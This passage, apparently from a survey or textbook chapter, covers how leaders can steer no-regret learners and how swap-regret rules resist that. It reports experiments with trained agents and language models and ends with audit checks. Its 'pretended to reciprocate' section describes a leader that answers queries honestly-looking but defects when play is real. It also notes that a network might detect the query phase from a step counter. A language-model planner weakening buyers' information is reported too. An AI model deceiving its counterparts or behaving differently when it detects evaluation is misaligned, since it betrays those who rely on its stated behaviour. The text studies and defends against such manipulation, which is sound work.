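The leader can't profit from the order of its actions here (Theorem 5), because anything it gains is the follower's loss, and the regret bound limits that loss.

### The Blum–Mansour construction

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. Hartline gives a short account of it. A follower with n actions runs n copies of an ordinary rule such as multiplicative weights, one copy for each action. In each round, copy a recommends a probability distribution $q_a$ over all n actions. The follower then finds a distribution α that satisfies

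$$\alpha_j=\sum_a\alpha_a\,q_{a,j}\quad\text{for every action } j,$$

and draws its action from α. It can think of this as choosing copy a with probability $\alpha_a$ and following that copy's recommendation. The equation ensures that it is exactly as likely to consult copy j as to play action j. After the round, it multiplies all the payoffs by $\alpha_a$ before giving them to copy a, so each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the follower was likely to play that copy's action.

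Copy a has low regret on the payoffs it receives, so its recommendations do nearly as well on those payoffs as any single replacement for action a. The equation for α ensures that the payoffs from all the copies' recommendations add up to the follower's expected payoff. The follower's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

In the first half of the Top-then-Bottom game, the follower mostly plays Left, so the copy for Left receives most of the payoffs and its total for Mid falls far behind. The other two copies receive much less, so their totals for Mid are only a little behind. Suppose that some time after the leader switches to Bottom, the copies recommend the following.

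| Copy | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Left | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| For Mid | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| For Right | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The solution for α is 10 percent Left, 80 percent Mid and 10 percent Right. The copy for Left still never recommends Mid, but it sends the follower to Right, and the copy for Right sends the follower to Mid.

Hartline repeats an interpretation from earlier work that when a follower changes its action, the change marks off a set of rounds in which something was different. Low swap regret requires the follower to make full use of that information. The follower in the original run switched from Left to Right after round 550 but continued to judge Mid by what had happened before then.

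### What the protection costs

The price is slower learning. Hartline's bound for multiplicative weights was $2h\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ per round for payoffs with a range of h, and simply adding up the regrets of n copies multiplies it by n. With copies that don't need to know the horizon in advance, the bound improves to

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{n\ln n}{T}}.$$

To get the same guarantee for swap regret as for ordinary regret, a follower therefore needs n times as many rounds. With three actions the increase is modest, but with 100 actions, 10,000 rounds become a million. The follower also has to store n sets of totals and solve a system of n equations each round. Hartline notes that the construction also works with bandit feedback.

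In the Top-then-Bottom game, the bound limits the leader to about 0.046 per round over 100,000 rounds, while the same plan earns about 0.80 against multiplicative weights. Over 1,000 rounds, the limit is 0.46, which is more than the 0.26 the leader actually gets against multiplicative weights. For the boat, the limit is about 2.33 a night over 10,000 nights, which is no lower than what its plan earns against fictitious play. Over a million nights, the limit falls to about 2.03. These are worst-case bounds, so a follower may do much better in practice, but they guarantee very little in a short game.

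Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce the dependence on n. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025), two independent papers from 2023 and 2024 showed that a follower can achieve low swap regret in any online learning problem where it can achieve low ordinary regret.

### Every other rule fails in some game

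*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that followers need a rule with low swap regret to get this protection. If a rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader playing against that rule earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value would give it.

Let π be the replacement that would have gained the follower R. In the new game, the leader's actions produce the original payoffs for the follower, and the leader itself earns

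$$A_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(B_{i\,\pi(j)}-B_{ij}\big),$$

half of what the follower would gain by making the replacement. A follower that knows the leader's strategy and best-responds to it has nothing to gain from any replacement, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero. But if the leader reproduces the original sequence, the rule makes the same mistakes again and the leader collects R/2.

Mansour and colleagues keep the game from growing with T by giving the leader $2^n$ actions, one for each way of assigning payoffs of 1 or −1 to the follower's n actions. The leader can mix these actions to produce any payoffs in between.

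Deng and colleagues' game is close to this design. If π replaces Right with Mid and leaves the other actions unchanged, the formula gives the leader −1/2 for Top against Right and 1/2 for Bottom against Right, while the corresponding payoffs in their game are −2 and 2.

Together with Theorem 6, this means that in two-player games without private information, the rules that no leader can manipulate are exactly those with no swap regret. But the converse shows only that a leader can manipulate any other rule in at least one game. A follower that will only play constant-sum games, or only choose between two actions, can safely use multiplicative weights.

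### What the leader can bring about

Another way to compare learning rules is by their menus. A rule's menu is the set of long-run joint frequencies of leader and follower actions that a leader can produce by playing against it. The menu of fictitious play in the Top-then-Bottom game includes the point with 50 percent Top with Left, 5 percent Bottom with Left, and 45 percent Bottom with Right. Given its payoffs, the leader picks the point on the menu with the highest payoff.

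If the follower has no swap regret, every point on the menu is a mixture of outcomes. In each outcome, the leader plays some fixed strategy and the follower best-responds. The leader's payoff from a mixture can't exceed its payoff from the best outcome in it, so the leader can do just as well by playing a single fixed strategy. This holds whatever the leader wants, so the follower doesn't need to know the leader's goals.

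Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these rules have minimal menus and are Pareto-optimal. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well for the follower under all possible leader payoffs and better under some.

A Pareto-optimal learning rule can still do worse than another rule against some leaders. In one of Guruganesh and colleagues' contract examples, a mean-based worker earned about 45 from an employer that changed his pay over time, but would have earned nothing under the fixed contract that was best for the employer. If the worker had used a no-swap-regret rule, the employer couldn't have done much better than with that fixed contract and would have had little reason to offer him more. This worker is better off being steered, but he would have to know that about his employer before choosing a rule.

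### Followers with private information

In a Bayesian game, the follower has a type, such as a buyer's value for the item on sale, that changes from round to round and that the leader can't see. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type isn't enough to prevent steering.

In Braverman and colleagues' sale, for example, the item is free for 600 rounds and then costs 1 for the next 600. The buyer stops buying after round 800 when his value is 1/4, but always buys when it is 1/2 or 1.

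The buyer has no swap regret when each of his possible values is considered separately. If his value is 1/4, his gains and losses cancel out by round 800, and he is right to stop buying then. If his value is 1/2, they cancel out by the end of the sale, and if it is 1, he never loses by buying. The seller still earns a third more than any fixed price would bring.

The seller succeeds because the average price the buyer responds to depends on his value. If his value is 1/2, he responds to an average of 1/2 over the whole sale. If it is 1/4, he responds to an average of 1/4 up to round 800 and a price of 1 after that. A seller that commits to a fixed price has to offer the same price whatever the buyer's value.

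To detect the mistake, we have to treat the buyer's whole plan, which specifies a bid for each value, as a single action. In the last 400 rounds, the price is 1 and he plans to buy whenever his value is at least 1/2. His value is 1/2 in a quarter of those rounds, and he loses 1/2 each time. A better plan would have saved him 400 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 50.

Mansour and colleagues' "polytope swap regret" generalises this calculation to randomised plans. A randomised plan can often be divided into deterministic plans in more than one way, and the definition uses the division that gives the lowest regret. They prove that low polytope swap regret limits the leader to the Bayesian version of V. However, the running time and regret bound of their algorithm both grow with the number of deterministic plans, which is $10^{20}$ with ten possible bids and 20 possible values. They also define an easier measure,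 linear swap regret, which compares the follower only with linear changes to its plan. A follower must keep linear swap regret low to avoid manipulation, but doing so isn't always enough.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solve much of this problem with "profile swap regret". They average the two sides' joint play over the whole game, then split that average into pairs of one leader strategy and one follower strategy. For each possible split, they add up how much the follower would gain by best-responding to the leader's strategy in each pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest of these totals.

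Keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of games that includes Bayesian games and games with several moves, such as poker. A polynomial-time algorithm limits the leader's total gain to $O(\sqrt{dT})$, where d is the dimension of the game and T is the number of rounds. Although a follower can guarantee that its profile swap regret is low, calculating that regret from a record of play is NP-hard, which makes it harder to audit a deployed system from its logs.

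The right measure of regret also depends on what the follower sees. Profile swap regret suits a follower that observes the leader's actions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that polytope swap regret is the right measure for a follower that observes only the payoff each of its own options would have given.

Buyers in auctions can use simpler rules, such as online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a strategy in small steps. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, credit a 2024 paper with showing that this method can't be manipulated if the buyer's strategy depends on how his value ranks among possible values.

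### Several followers at once

A leader can always get close to V against one no-regret follower, but *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that this guarantee can fail against two.

In his first example, two followers each choose to go north or south, and each earns 1 if they meet. The leader has only one action, and it earns 1 if they both go south and 0 if they both go north. With ties broken in the leader's favour, its Stackelberg value is 1. But two no-regret followers who start in the north can stay there forever, since neither would gain by moving alone, and the leader then earns 0.

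In his second example, the leader can do worse than in any Nash equilibrium between the followers, so the problem is not just that the benchmark is too optimistic about which equilibrium they will choose. The leader now earns 0 whenever the followers meet, 1 if the first goes north and the second south, and −1 if the first goes south and the second north. It earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the followers. Yet they can repeat a cycle of three rounds, in which both go north, then both go south, then the first goes south and the second north. Each follower averages 2/3 per round and has no swap regret, while the leader averages −1/3.

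The followers never communicate, but they all react to the same history, so their actions become correlated. Their play forms a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of actions in which no player, knowing only its own action, would gain by switching to another. D'Andrea proves that against followers who avoid regret over such switches, the leader can secure its payoff from the worst correlated equilibrium that its chosen strategy allows.

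Several followers can also be easier to exploit than one. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two followers each earn 1 by matching the leader's choice of 0 or 1, and the leader earns 1 when the followers disagree with each other. Both followers run the Blum–Mansour construction with the same settings and see the same history, so in every round they choose 1 with the same probability p. They draw their actions independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

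If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, p stays very close to one half and the leader earns at least 1/2 − 1/(8T) per round. If it draws 0 or 1 at random with equal odds, after T rounds one will usually have come up about √T more times than the other. With a learning rate of 1/√T, that gap is enough to push both followers toward the same choice, so they disagree less often. Drawing with any other fixed odds pushes them further.

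Collina and colleagues prove that the leader gains at least about 0.00001 per round by alternating, provided the game is long enough. Their proof is very conservative, and an approximation based on the same formulas puts the gain at about 0.015. They measure manipulation against the leader's best fixed mix with the same followers, not against the Stackelberg value V. With ties broken in the leader's favour, V is 1 here, because followers facing even odds are indifferent and could always disagree. So the example shows that the leader benefits from changing its actions in a pattern, but not that it earns more than V.

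Their remedy is for the followers to coordinate without sharing any random numbers. The aim is to keep average play close to a mixture of outcomes in which the leader plays a fixed strategy and the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In each round they do the following:

1. They add up the differences so far between actual play and the target outcomes from earlier rounds.
2. They imagine a leader whose payoffs are given by those accumulated differences, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game between that leader and themselves.
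3. Each follower plays its own part of that equilibrium, and the equilibrium becomes the target for the round.

The imaginary leader's strategy is a best response in step 2, so the real leader cannot push play further in the direction of the accumulated error. The squared size of that error therefore grows by at most 2 per round, and after T rounds average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the desired set. A further modification lets a leader that keeps to one strategy reach every outcome in the set, so the leader gains nothing in the long run by switching strategies. Each follower also keeps low swap regret.

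The followers have to know one another's payoffs, but not the leader's. Each follower can use the leader's past actions to work out what the others should be doing, and so what its own payoffs should be. If its actual payoffs differ too much from these, it concludes that someone has left the arrangement and switches to a Blum–Mansour rule of its own.

The main obstacle is computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is intractable in general. Collina and colleagues show that no alternative avoids this difficulty in all games. They construct a leader with one action for each switch a follower could make, and each action's payoff to the leader equals what the follower would gain from that switch. The leader gains whenever the followers aren't close to a Nash equilibrium, so followers that keep it from exceeding its benchmark have to find one. Under a standard assumption in complexity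 theory, no polynomial-time rules can do this in every game. If the followers could share private random numbers, they could act as a single follower and avoid the problem, but competitors in a market may not trust each other enough, and regulators may not allow it.

### Whether to learn at all

A rule with no swap regret limits the leader to V, but the outcome that gives the leader V may still be bad for the follower. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks why a player would choose to be the one who learns. His main example comes from two firms deciding how much to produce. Rowena's payoffs come first and Colin's second.

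| | Colin: Small | Colin: Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: Moderate** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena: Large** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena earns more from producing Moderate than Large, whatever Colin does. If both firms learn, they settle on Moderate and earn 13 each. But if Rowena always produces Large, Colin learns to produce Small, and she earns 15 while he earns 7.

Colin's rule is "uncoupled", meaning it uses his own payoffs and the actions he has seen, but not Rowena's payoffs. All the single-follower rules in this section are uncoupled. Schipper considers a second game in which Large gives Rowena 17 or 14 and everything else is the same. Large is then her better action, so a rule that finds the equilibrium of every game must lead Colin to Small. Since Colin's rule responds to the same actions in the same way in both games, Rowena can play the first game as if it were the second.

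Schipper's Proposition 1 generalises this. No uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in every finite game is a best reply to itself when we average payoffs over all games. The result still holds if the rule leads only to correlated equilibrium, as rules with no swap regret do when everyone uses them. By Proposition 2, a player who teaches an opponent using such a rule earns at least the average payoff from the best pure commitment, which is strictly more than it would earn by learning.

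Low swap regret wouldn't change Colin's position much, because it only prevents Rowena from earning more than her Stackelberg value of 15.5. She can still earn that much by producing Moderate half the time and Large the other half while Colin produces Small. He then earns 9.5, still well below 13.

Schipper shows that Rowena can sometimes teach Colin without knowing his payoffs in advance. If Colin's rule uses only a fixed number of past rounds and Rowena has a longer memory than he does, she can work out what he wants from how he responds, then start teaching him. The exceptions Schipper finds are games in which there is little to teach, such as those where each player can find its equilibrium action by discarding dominated options, and those where both players prefer the same outcome.

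The objection is strongest when two patient players of similar size face each other. A small bidder on a large platform may be unable to teach the platform anything, so learning could be its best option. Teaching also works only if the other side learns. If Colin keeps producing Moderate while Rowena keeps producing Large, she earns 9 and he earns 6.

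## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The results so far assume a leader that works out how followers will learn and plans around it. In experiments, people and trained AI agents shape their histories, but an agent can do this without planning, because training rewarded it. To tell the difference, an experimenter can find an action that reduces the leader's immediate reward and benefits it only through the followers' later responses, then replace the followers with ones that don't learn. A leader that planned the action should drop it at once, while one acting out of habit will need new experience first.

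### People as teachers

Economists call this behaviour strategic teaching. In Karabag and colleagues' driving simulator, people were followers, but in an experiment by Duersch and colleagues (2010) they could lead. The subjects played a Cournot duopoly, the same kind of production game as Rowena and Colin's, against computer programs that learned.

A simple version shows why programmed opponents are useful. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, but never below zero. If both firms produce 4, each earns 16 and neither can gain by changing its output alone. Now suppose a person runs one firm and a program runs the other, always giving the best response to the person's previous output. A person who always produces 6 teaches the program to cut its output to 3, much as Rowena taught Colin, and earns 18 a round from the second round on.

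The person can do even better by flooding the market. If she produces 12, the price falls to zero and she earns nothing, but the program produces nothing in the next round. She then produces 7 and earns 35, produces 5 and earns 22.5, and floods the market again. She averages about 19.2 per round, above the Stackelberg value of 18. Nobody who cared only about the current round would choose to earn nothing, so a subject who repeatedly floods the market is probably thinking about the program's next move. When two people play each other, large outputs are harder to interpret, because spite or a mistaken guess about the other player could also cause them.

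Schipper cites this study as evidence that people teach to their own advantage and can move their opponents away from equilibrium. He reads studies by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) and by Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) the same way. Camerer and colleagues estimated how many players teach. Their estimate depends on their model of learning, because they had to infer from a player's choices whether she was adapting to her partner or trying to influence his choices.

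Teaching can also help both sides. Hyndman and colleagues (2012) found that it helped some pairs reach equilibrium. Suppose a safe project always pays 3, while a risky one pays two players 4 each if both choose it and nothing to a player who chooses it alone. A player who goes by observed frequencies will choose the risky project only after the other player has chosen it more than three quarters of the time.

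If both players chose the safe project in the first three rounds, a teacher has to choose the risky one ten times in a row before her partner joins her. She loses 30 points doing this and then gains 1 point a round, so she needs another 30 rounds to break even. If her partner responded only to the previous round, she would need to teach for one round and would break even three rounds later. A person who doesn't teach in a short experiment may therefore understand teaching well and have decided that it wasn't worth the lost points.

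### Opponent shaping

In machine learning, the corresponding field is called opponent shaping. An early method was LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, LOLA assumes that the follower is about to take one learning step and calculates how the leader's policy will affect that step:

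$$\psi\ \leftarrow\ \psi+\alpha\,\nabla_\psi\,J_L\big(\psi,\ \phi+\eta\,\nabla_\phi J_F(\psi,\phi)\big).$$

Here ψ and φ are the numbers that define the leader's and follower's policies, $J_L$ and $J_F$ are their expected payoffs, and α and η are their learning rates. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change raises a payoff fastest.

Suppose the leader chooses a number x, the follower chooses y, and the leader earns xy at the follower's expense. The follower's next step will change y to y − ηx, where η is its step size, so the leader maximises x(y − ηx). The slope of this payoff with respect to x is y − 2ηx, while an ordinary learner would use y. The extra term discourages the leader from making x large in either direction, because a larger x makes the follower change y by more, which reduces the leader's payoff.

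With both learning rates at 0.1, two ordinary learners spiral away from the equilibrium at zero. After 200 updates, they are about 2.7 times as far from it as when they started. If the leader uses LOLA, they spiral inward, and the distance falls to less than half its starting value.

LOLA requires the leader to know how the follower learns, and it accounts for only one of the follower's learning steps. Later methods relaxed both restrictions. Stackelberg actor-critic methods estimate how the follower's eventual best response changes with the leader's policy. M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), a 2022 method, doesn't need a formula for the follower's learning step.

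In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) say their approach has a different purpose from these methods. Opponent shaping aims to predict and exploit the follower's learning, so it lets the follower learn only a little between the leader's updates. Their approach scores the leader only after the follower has finished adapting, so that the leader finds a strategy that still works once the follower has had time to respond.

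To do this, they make the follower's adaptation part of the leader's training. In each training episode, the follower first asks the leader what it would do in various situations, or plays practice games against it. The leader earns nothing during this phase. The two then play the real game, and training uses the leader's payoff from that game to adjust all of its actions, including its answers to the follower's questions.

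Repeating the follower's learning for every new leader policy is slow, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes train one follower in advance against many leaders. It can then adapt to a new leader after a few queries. In 12 repeated two-action games, this method reached nearly the best possible payoff after about 50,000 steps of play. An earlier method had similar results after 1.28 billion steps. Its developers published no learning curves, so it may have reached those results much sooner.

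*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to larger problems. The October 2026 version includes an online platform that can't see sellers' costs and decides which sellers to display while their pricing algorithms adapt. The platform's learned rule gave consumers 8.4 percent more surplus than the best fixed price cap, but another threshold rule did even better.

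In another experiment, two agents played *Space Invaders* and traded ammunition. When the seller led, it received about 0.42 more per trade than when the buyer led, and its payoff was about 2.1 higher over a game with five trades. The researchers trained 25 leaders in each role, but all the leaders in a role faced the same pretrained follower, so the experiment doesn't show how much the advantage would vary between followers.

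### A leader that pretended to reciprocate

This training method also creates an opportunity for deception. Gerstgrasser and Parkes demonstrated this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, where the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A leader can persuade the follower to cooperate by committing to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the follower's previous action. Gerstgrasser and Parkes deliberately gave the leader an extra input that was 0 during the follower's queries and 1 during the real game. The leader learned to answer the queries as if it were playing tit-for-tat. The follower therefore cooperated in the real game, where the leader defected in every round.

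The follower had finished learning before the game and used the leader's answers to decide how to play. In the 2026 version of the experiment, each training game paired it with one of the eight possible fixed policies for a leader that remembers only the follower's last action. Those leaders always played as they had answered, so the follower had no reason to learn what to do when a leader's actions contradicted its answers. In the real game, it kept cooperating even though it could see the leader defecting.

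That version reports the size of the gain in five-round games. Across 25 random seeds and several learning rates, every leader with the flag earned 0 per round, compared with −0.8 for every leader without it. A leader earns −0.8 per round if it defects in the first round and then honestly copies the follower. The deceived follower earned −3 per round, although it could have guaranteed at least −2 by always defecting.

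Gerstgrasser and Parkes' remedy is to hide from the leader whether it is answering a query or making a real move. Without a flag distinguishing the two, a leader that responds only to its current observation has to answer a query about a situation as it would act in that situation. If the leader has a memory, the designers can clear it between queries or add a training penalty for behaving differently in the two phases. Gerstgrasser and Parkes warn that removing an explicit flag may not be enough, since a neural network could infer the phase from a step counter, and a network with memory could keep its own count.

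The 2026 version proves that under this restriction, the best policy in training is also the leader's best commitment against that follower. The leader can still react to earlier events in the game, but it can't tell from the sequence of queries that it is being questioned. The restriction protects the follower only if whoever trains the leader imposes it, so a follower that meets someone else's leader can't assume that the leader's answers describe how it will play.

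### What training rewarded

The deceptive leader's policy was a linear rule that turned its current observation and the flag into action probabilities. It could not simulate the follower or compare possible futures, although its behavior looks planned. Training had strengthened the answers that came before high payoffs, and these happened to be misleading.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. It describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as especially likely to produce policies that exploit loopholes. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers built to see whether a system would manipulate someone. The tit-for-tat case is closer to such a test, because the researchers supplied the flag to show what could go wrong, although they didn't tell the leader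 how to use it.

Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues use an even simpler game to show how much the outcome depends on which actions training rewards. The leader and follower each choose 0 or 1. The leader loses 1 point if it chooses 1 and gains 2 points if the follower chooses 1, while the follower does best by matching the leader. The follower sees one action drawn from the leader's strategy and copies it, and the leader then draws a new action for the real game.

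This is the sampling model with N = 1. If the leader chooses 1 with probability p, it earns 2p on average from the follower's choice and loses p from its own, so its payoff is p and it should always choose 1. (Against a follower who knew p, it could earn 1.5 by choosing 1 half the time, if the follower broke the tie in its favour.)

The researchers trained two versions of this leader, both starting from p = 1/2 and playing the same game against the same follower. Training credited the final payoff to both of the leader's draws in one version and only to the second draw in the other. After 1,000 updates with each of 25 seeds, the leader trained with credit for both draws earned an average of 0.989, and the other earned 0.011. The lower-scoring leader had learned to avoid the penalty for choosing 1 because its training ignored the first draw's effect on the follower. Each leader's policy was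 a single number, so neither could plan. In this game, whether the leader learned to shape its history depended entirely on how training assigned credit.

A leader can also fail to learn the value of a threat during training. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove this for a modified prisoner's dilemma in which retaliating always lowers the leader's payoff by 1 point in the current round. Tit-for-tat is still the leader's best policy because it makes the follower cooperate. But if the follower adapts perfectly before the game starts, it never defects against a leader that would retaliate, so that leader never faces a defection from which it could learn the value of retaliating.

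The leader encounters defections only when its policy is too weak to deter them. In those games, forgiving a defection earns −2 and punishing it earns −3, so the leader learns to forgive. The follower then always defects. The same problem arose with the chain store's rivals, because successful deterrence left no fights in the record. Including the follower's queries in training solves the problem. When the follower asks what the leader would do after a defection, training can reward the answer "retaliate" for the cooperation that follows. Methods that score whole policies instead of individual actions can also find the threat to retaliate.

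The timing of rewards also matters. In another experiment from the 2026 version, the leader and follower each choose A or B. If both choose A, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0.001; if both choose B, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. The follower should choose A if it expects the leader to choose A, but it learns this slowly because it gains so little.

When the leader's score counted only the game after the follower had finished learning, all 25 leaders got the follower to choose A and earned 2. When the score also included the ten learning games, only 5 of 25 did. If the leader lost 5 points for failing to coordinate, none did. The leaders that didn't get the follower to choose A earned 1, because the rounds they needed for teaching counted against them in training. The researchers note that including the learning games in the score is sensible if the designer cares about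 what happens while the followers are still learning, as might be the case with human participants.

### A language model that manages other buyers' information

Trained leaders with simple policies can influence followers without planning. Language models are more likely to plan, since a researcher can give them a new situation and goal without training them on it. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to influence a sequence of buyers, also played by language models, who were deciding whether to buy a car.

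Each buyer sees what earlier buyers did and receives a private message about the car. The planner controls only how reliable each message is. It doesn't know whether the car is good, and it can't lie or choose which facts to reveal. The buyers know the reliability, and the planner must pay to move it from its normal level. An altruistic planner wants buyers to choose correctly, while a biased one wants them to buy whether or not the car is good. The planner influences the record of purchases that later buyers learn from, but it isn't a leader with a visible record of its own.

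Let b be the probability that the car is good, given what everyone can see, and let q be the probability that the next message is correct. A buyer who uses Bayes' rule follows the message if

$$1-q\ \le\ b\ \le\ q$$

and otherwise ignores it. If she ignores it, her choice reveals nothing new, so the next buyer starts with the same b. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose b is 0.65 and messages are normally correct 70 percent of the time. A negative message would lower the buyer's estimate to about 0.44, and she wouldn't buy. If a biased planner reduces the reliability to 64 percent, the same message lowers her estimate only to about 0.51, so she buys. Every later buyer will do the same as long as the planner keeps reliability that low. The buyers calculate correctly and know exactly how reliable the messages are.

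Arghal and colleagues worked out the best policy for each kind of planner. When opinion is slightly against the car, the biased planner may also weaken the messages, but it keeps them strong enough that a chance positive message can change a buyer's mind. When opinion is more negative, the planner may pay for more reliable messages in a last attempt to escape the cascade.

The language model's choices were within 10 percent of the best policy for most values of b. When the car was bad, both biased planners, the language model and the calculated policy, reduced buyers' total welfare by 40 to 50 percent compared with leaving the messages alone.

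Compared with Bayes' rule, the buyers reacted too little to messages that agreed with their beliefs and too much to those that disagreed, so it took a stronger public opinion to start a cascade. The language-model planner changed its spending more gradually than is optimal in theory, and it kept spending when opinion was strongly negative. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as an adaptation to the buyers' biases.

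A simpler explanation is that the model avoided extreme numbers, a tendency they also report. An altruistic planner who cares only about the current buyer should choose either normal or perfect reliability, while one who cares about later buyers should sometimes choose a level in between, just high enough for each purchase to reveal something. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that avoided extremes would also choose intermediate levels, even if it didn't account for later buyers.

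Arghal and colleagues also tried the calculated policy on the language-model buyers, and it did worse than it had with ideal buyers. This confirms that the buyers' biases matter, but it doesn't show that the planner understood them. A better test of that would pair the same language-model planner with buyers who follow Bayes' rule. If the planner had been adapting to biased buyers, its spending should move closer to the calculated policy.

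### Language models that see each other's records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of building a reputation. It tested six language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

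In the reputation condition, players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's past interactions. Suppose future partners cooperate only with players who have never defected. A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so a clean record is worth keeping if she expects to play at least one more round on average.

If the record shows only a player's own actions, someone who defects to punish a defector will look like a defector to her next partner. Players can recognise justified punishment only if they also see how her earlier partners had behaved, so the record in *CoopEval* includes those partners' own interactions.

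When the models played each game only once, they all defected. Cooperation was more common under some of the arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Binding contracts and mediators that chose on the players' behalf worked best, while a visible record was less effective. Models that played each other repeatedly cooperated much less when their partners varied.

The comparison between conditions provides some evidence of planning. Tewolde and colleagues didn't retrain the models between conditions, so a fixed habit alone doesn't explain why a model would defect in a single game but cooperate when future partners can see its record. But these games are well known, and a model may have learned from its training text to cooperate when its reputation is at stake, without working out how its next partner will respond.

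The models' written explanations usually mentioned self-interest and equilibrium strategies. This is consistent with deliberate planning, but a model can also write a plausible explanation for a choice it made for other reasons. Changing the incentives would be more informative than reading the explanations. If future partners couldn't see the record, or if they cooperated regardless of what was in it, a selfish model that had been protecting its reputation should start to defect.

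Language models may also have difficulty influencing partners through threats. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues in which earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A partner who learns from such a record will find that defecting brings little retaliation.

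## Testing a system that learns from observed behaviour

The five checks below help judge whether other agents can steer a particular learning system, such as a bidding program or a fraud filter, through the data it learns from. They are in order of increasing effort. The early ones need only a description of the system, while the last needs a working copy.

### Who produces the history, and what do they gain?

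Testing should start with a list of everyone whose actions enter the data. The tester should then estimate how much each of them would gain from every possible response by the system, and how much they would lose by changing their behaviour enough to alter that response. A weather station gains nothing from the forecasts people make with its readings. The coastguard gains more from steering the smuggler than it loses by behaving differently, so he should distrust its record.

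This check can miss agents that mislead others without planning to. Rewards alone can produce misleading behaviour, as the experiments with trained leaders showed, so for an AI agent we have to ask what its training rewarded. A single agent may also supply data under many names. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that users of online platforms can create extra accounts quickly and cheaply. Someone whose own actions never appear in the data may still decide which records are kept, like the sellers who erase bad reviews.

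### How many observations come before a costly decision?

A small sample matters most when the estimate is close to a point where the system would change its response. We can measure that distance in standard errors of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the estimate and $N$ is the number of observations. If the smuggler has seen 12 northern patrols in 30 nights, his estimate is 0.40 and he stays in port. The boundary at 1/3 is less than one standard error away, so he may well be wrong. With 120 northern patrols in 300 nights, his estimate is the same but the boundary is 2.4 standard errors away.

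More observations of honest behaviour don't help if they come from situations where cheating would have gained little. A seller with 200 honest sales of £10 items has given up at most £2,000 by not cheating. If the next order is for £5,000, the seller could have built the record to steal that one payment. So as well as counting observations, we should compare what someone gave up to build a record with what the next decision is worth to them.

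### Can we treat the data as independent draws?

The simplest test compares an early part of the record with a later one. In the boat's 300-night plan, 67 percent of the patrols in the first half went north and none in the second half did. If each night's patrol were drawn independently at a constant rate, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 percentage points. But the smuggler needed to notice the change soon after night 100. If he had compared the last ten nights with all the earlier ones, he could have stopped running south on night 110, after losing 40 of the 200 points he had won, instead of losing all 200.

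The test should also flag records that are too even, such as those of a guard who protects target 1 exactly four times in every ten shifts. We should split the data by what the system was doing at the time. The leader that pretended to play tit-for-tat answered every query consistently, so only comparing its answers with its real moves would have exposed it.

Comparing the first and second halves of a leader's history can miss slow changes. If a leader lowers a probability steadily from 45 to 35 percent over 200 rounds, the two halves differ by only 5 percentage points on average, with a standard error of about 7. An agent that consistently pretends to have different goals also passes, because its behaviour never changes. Failing the test doesn't prove manipulation either, since honest agents change their behaviour when prices or seasons change.

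### What do the logs show?

An auditor can compute the system's swap regret from its log, and repeating the calculation is worthwhile. Here is what a running audit of the smuggler's log would have found.

| Night | Smuggler's swap regret | Boat's total | Total at the Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| 150 | 0 | 250 | 300 |
| 200 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 300 | 700 | 600 |

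The log shows no sign of a problem through night 150. By night 200, swap regret reaches 100, while the boat has only matched its Stackelberg value. In this game, a regular audit gives a warning before the boat gains anything overall.

A log that shows no manipulation may only mean that nobody has tried it yet. For example, fictitious play builds up almost no swap regret against a leader that always takes the same action, but it can still be manipulated.

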